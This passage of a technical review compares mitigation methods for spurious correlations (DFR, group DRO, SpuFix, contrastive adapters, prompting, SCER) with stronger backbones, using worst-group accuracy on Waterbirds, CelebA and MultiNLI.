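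DFR did not improve the best group DRO runs, so group DRO can evidently learn a nearly optimal head by itself if training stops at the right time. After the full training run, its WGA was only 68.5% on Waterbirds, no better than ERM's, and 66.3% on CelebA. DFR raised the WGA of these same networks to 88.2% and 90.4%. Training for too long had damaged the head, but the features still contained most of the useful information.

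Izmailov and colleagues describe group DRO's remaining advantage after DFR as very small compared with the gain from a better backbone. This is true on the satellite images, where group DRO added 0.9 points and the best backbone added 9.0, but less so on CelebA, where they added 1.7 and 2.8 points.

### Two backbones and two heads on Waterbirds

The same paper reports the four numbers needed to compare changing the backbone with changing the mitigation method. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and the ConvNeXt Large on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k.

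| Backbone | ERM | DFR | Gain from DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.8% | 91.1% | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 88.9% | 97.2% | 8.3 |
| Gain from the backbone | 20.1 | 6.1 | 28.4 for both changes |

Applying DFR to a ResNet-50 trained with ERM adds 22.3 points, and changing only the backbone adds 20.1. Making both changes adds 28.4 points, 14 fewer than the sum of the separate gains, so the two gains partly overlap.

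Some overlap was inevitable, since adding 42.4 points to 68.8% would give an accuracy of 111%. The gains can also be measured as the share of errors on the worst group that each change removes. DFR removes 71% of these errors with ResNet-50 and 75% with ConvNeXt Large, while changing the backbone removes 64% under ERM and 69% under DFR. By this measure, each change works about as well after the other as it does alone, so someone who already has a strong backbone still has good reason to retrain the head.

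The frozen backbones that Darbinyan and colleagues tested on Waterbirds followed a similar pattern. Replacing a biased head with a balanced one removed 57% of ResNet-50's worst-group errors and 53% of DINOv2's, although ResNet-50's gain in worst-group accuracy was nearly four times as large in percentage points.

It is unclear from the table whether a user who can make only one change should apply DFR or switch to a stronger backbone. DFR on ResNet-50 beats plain ERM on ConvNeXt Large by 2.2 points, which is close to the 2.0-point standard deviation of ResNet-50's ERM score over three runs. In another experiment, Izmailov and colleagues report 92.9% for ResNet-50 with DFR. Using that figure would increase DFR's lead to 4.0 points and reduce the gain from switching backbones when both use DFR to 4.3 points.

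The gain from the backbone also combines the effects of architecture, size and pretraining data, and it might be smaller on a task that overlaps less with ImageNet-21k's classes.

### CelebA and MultiNLI

On CelebA, none of the 78 models that Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned with ERM had a WGA above 51%, while DFR raised ResNet-50 to 89.4% and ConvNeXt Large to 92.2%. ResNet-50 with DFR therefore beat every newer backbone without DFR by at least 38 points.

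One likely reason is that better features don't resolve borderline cases. Few men in the training set are blond, so when a man's hair colour is unclear, predicting "not blond" lowers a classifier's average loss. Human labellers often disagree about blond hair, which suggests that such cases are common. DFR's balanced sample contains as many blond men as men with other hair colours, so defaulting to "not blond" for men no longer lowers the loss.

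The class-balancing results fit this explanation. Drawing both classes equally often and stopping at the best validation WGA raised ResNet-50's WGA to 76.8% on CelebA, though with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. The same procedure added less than six points on Waterbirds. Much of the problem on CelebA evidently comes from the proportions of the training data, which the choice of backbone cannot change.

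The 51% limit also applies only to backbones fine-tuned on CelebA's biased data with default settings. ERM reached 62.6% in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, which used group labels to choose the settings. The best zero-shot model in the audit by Sarridis and colleagues, a SigLIP transformer, scored 89.2% without any training on CelebA.

The result is the opposite on MultiNLI, where Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned four language models. They used a shorter training run than in the comparison with group DRO, so the BERT-Base figures differ slightly between the two.

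| Language model | ERM | DFR | Gain from DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 73.8% | 7.7 |
| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 76.6% | 6.0 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 82.3% | 1.9 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 84.8% | 3.6 |

Replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large added 15.1 points under ERM, about twice as much as DFR added to BERT-Base. With ERM alone, DeBERTa-Large scored 7.4 points higher than BERT-Base with DFR.

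The two benchmarks differ in how much useful information a weak backbone's features already contain. On CelebA, ResNet-50's features are good enough for a WGA of 89%, so retraining the head solves most of the problem. On MultiNLI, BERT-Base's features support a WGA of less than 74% even with a balanced head, and raising it further requires a better network.

### The cost of group labels

DFR has an advantage in all these comparisons because it uses information that ERM doesn't. On Waterbirds, the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land and the validation set has 133, so DFR more than triples the number that the classifier learns from. It also uses labels that identify them. Izmailov and colleagues note that most mitigation methods use the validation set only to choose settings.

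Changing the backbone requires no new images or group labels for the task. A fairer experiment would also add the validation images to ERM's training data, to separate the effect of the method from that of the extra images. The better backbone, ConvNeXt Large, also relied on labels, but these came from ImageNet-21k and the user did not have to provide them.

Some methods need fewer group labels. Holstege and colleagues compared DFR with Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) and NeuronTune, which also fit a new head to held-out data. AFR gives more weight to examples that the original network found hard. If p_i is the probability that the network gave the correct class of example i, n_{y_i} is the number of examples in that class, and γ controls the strength of the correction, the weight is proportional to

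$$\frac{e^{-\gamma p_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

AFR needs group labels only for the part of the validation data used to choose its settings, and NeuronTune needs no group labels. Before fitting the head, NeuronTune removes features that tend to have larger values on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones.

### SpuFix and ImageNet-21k pretraining

SpuFix subtracts the contribution of known spurious cues from a class score, without retraining or group labels from the user. *Spurious Features Everywhere* tested it on two architectures with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, which allows the same kind of calculation. The scores are spurious mAUC, where 1 is perfect.

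| Model | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-1k, SpuFix | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k, SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B AugReg | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.910 | 0.913 |

For both models, ImageNet-21k pretraining raised scores about seven times as much as SpuFix did. After the larger pretraining, SpuFix still helped the transformer almost as much as before (0.008 instead of 0.009). Its benefit for ConvNeXt-L shrank from 0.016 to 0.003, possibly because the larger pretraining had already weakened many of the cues that SpuFix removes. SpuFix also slightly improved some very strong models, raising BEiT-L from 0.921 to 0.927 and EVA-G from 0.919 to 0.925.

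SpuFix is a much lighter correction than DFR, so these results don't contradict those on CelebA. A claim that backbones matter more or less than mitigation methods is not very informative unless it specifies the method.

### Adapters on CLIP

Fine-tuning a large vision-language model is expensive, so much of the work on repairing CLIP leaves the backbone frozen. An adapter is a small network that transforms the backbone's feature vector before the program compares it with the text vectors for the classes. For a feature vector u, a typical adapter computes

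$$f(u)=W_2^{\top}\,\sigma\!\left(W_1^{\top}u\right)$$

The matrix W_1 compresses the vector, σ sets negative values to zero, and W_2 expands the result to the vector's original length. Training changes only the two matrices.

Training an adapter with ERM can raise WGA or sharply lower it. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* trained such adapters on the features of a CLIP ResNet-50. Compared with zero-shot classification, WGA rose from 36.6% to 60.8% on Waterbirds and from 6.0% to 70.7% on Living-17, but fell from 74.0% to 36.1% on CelebA. The backbone was the same throughout, so the adapter's training must have caused the fall. The adapters still beat linear probes on all four datasets for which the paper's main text gives scores.

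The study traces these failures to the distance between groups in feature space. Blond men and blond women belong to one class, but their feature vectors can lie far apart. Ordinary training sometimes fails to bring them together because it only pulls each image towards the text vector for its class. The proposed remedy, contrastive adapting, also pulls together images of the same class that start far apart and pushes apart nearby images of different classes. It does not use group labels in training.

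Contrastive adapters raised WGA above the zero-shot score on all nine benchmarks, by 8.5 to 56.0 points, with at most 0.3% as many parameters as the backbone. Gains of that size are comparable to the largest differences between backbones in this field. They look especially large because zero-shot classification is a weak baseline, and an ordinary adapter would have produced some of the improvement on datasets such as Waterbirds.

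### Prompts as a remedy

Changing the prompt takes even less effort but is much less reliable. Setlur and colleagues told the models to ignore the spurious feature, which helped CLIP slightly on Waterbirds and considerably on CelebA. With language models, the same instruction raised WGA by 1.4 points on MultiNLI but lowered it from 59.3% to 52.8% on CivilComments. Asking for both the label and the spurious feature never raised WGA by more than a point, and lowered it by five points on CivilComments.

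A more promising use of prompts is to have the model supply the missing group labels. Setlur and colleagues call their version Prompting for Robustness:

1. Describe the spurious feature in words and have the pretrained model detect it in each labelled training example.
2. Combine these predictions with the known class labels to form groups.
3. Train a head to minimize the loss of the worst-off group, as group DRO does.

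The method works because the models recognize spurious features well, with worst-group accuracy between 87% and 95% on four tasks. It improved on both zero-shot classification and ERM by at least 40%, averaged over the datasets, and came close to group DRO with human group labels. The user still has to know what the spurious feature is.

Larger backbones are better at detecting the spurious feature, so they should produce more accurate groups for the mitigation method to use. Pretrained models can also label groups in data that has no public group labels. Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, mark which of 2,400 chest X-rays show a chest drain. Using these labels, they found that classifiers trained on features from a medical version of CLIP had a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

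### Reliance on ResNet-50 in method papers

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues noted that almost all papers on Waterbirds and CelebA used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Some recent image experiments still use only ResNet-50, including those in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (SCER, 2025) and Holstege and colleagues' 2026 tests of DFR, AFR and NeuronTune. These two examples don't show how common the practice still is, and there are exceptions, such as *Single-weight Model Editing* (2025), which includes ViT-B/16.

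SCER illustrates what the practice leaves unclear. It calculates the average feature vector of each group, then finds two directions. The direction Δ_spur runs between different backgrounds of the same class, and Δ_core runs between different classes on the same background. SCER adds the following penalty to the loss on the worst group:

$$\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\text{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|_{\Sigma}-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,\text{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|_{\Sigma}$$

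Here β is the head's weights, cor measures how closely they align with a direction, the double bars measure the direction's length after adjusting for how the features vary together, and the λs set the strength of each part. The penalty discourages the network from separating backgrounds and encourages it to separate classes. Because it acts on the features as well as the head, it might improve the features themselves, which group DRO apparently does not do.

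On Waterbirds, SCER reached a WGA of 91.2% and DFR 91.0%, a difference of about one picture among the roughly 640 test pictures of waterbirds on land. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt Large added 6.1 points even after DFR. SCER did much better than its competitors in a harder test on coloured digits, where one group was missing from the training data. Its WGA was 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for group DRO.

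The SCER paper lists Waterbirds scores for 19 mitigation methods on ResNet-50. Only three (DFR, SCER and PDE, which gradually expands the training set) exceed the 88.9% that ConvNeXt Large reached with plain ERM. This comparison is rough, because group DRO scores only 78.6% in that list, 12 points less than Izmailov and colleagues got with more careful tuning and early stopping. The contrast is clearer on MultiNLI, where SCER raised BERT to 77.9% in a separate test that followed the set-up of Izmailov and colleagues, but DeBERTa-Large reached 81.2% with ERM alone.

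Holstege and colleagues tested whitening, LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing, and Liu and colleagues tested head retraining. Their results are some evidence that corrections still help on stronger backbones. But none of them compared the leading mitigation methods with one another on a strong backbone, so a ranking obtained on ResNet-50 may not hold there.

Methods that learn from a network's mistakes seem most likely to struggle when the network makes few of them. The validation set that Holstege and colleagues used has 13 pictures of waterbirds on land. A classifier that gets 69% of such pictures right would misclassify about four of them, while one that gets 89% right would misclassify one or two. With only one or two mistakes, NeuronTune would have almost nothing from which to identify the harmful features. DFR does not depend on mistakes, so it should be less affected, but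 it would still need the group labels.
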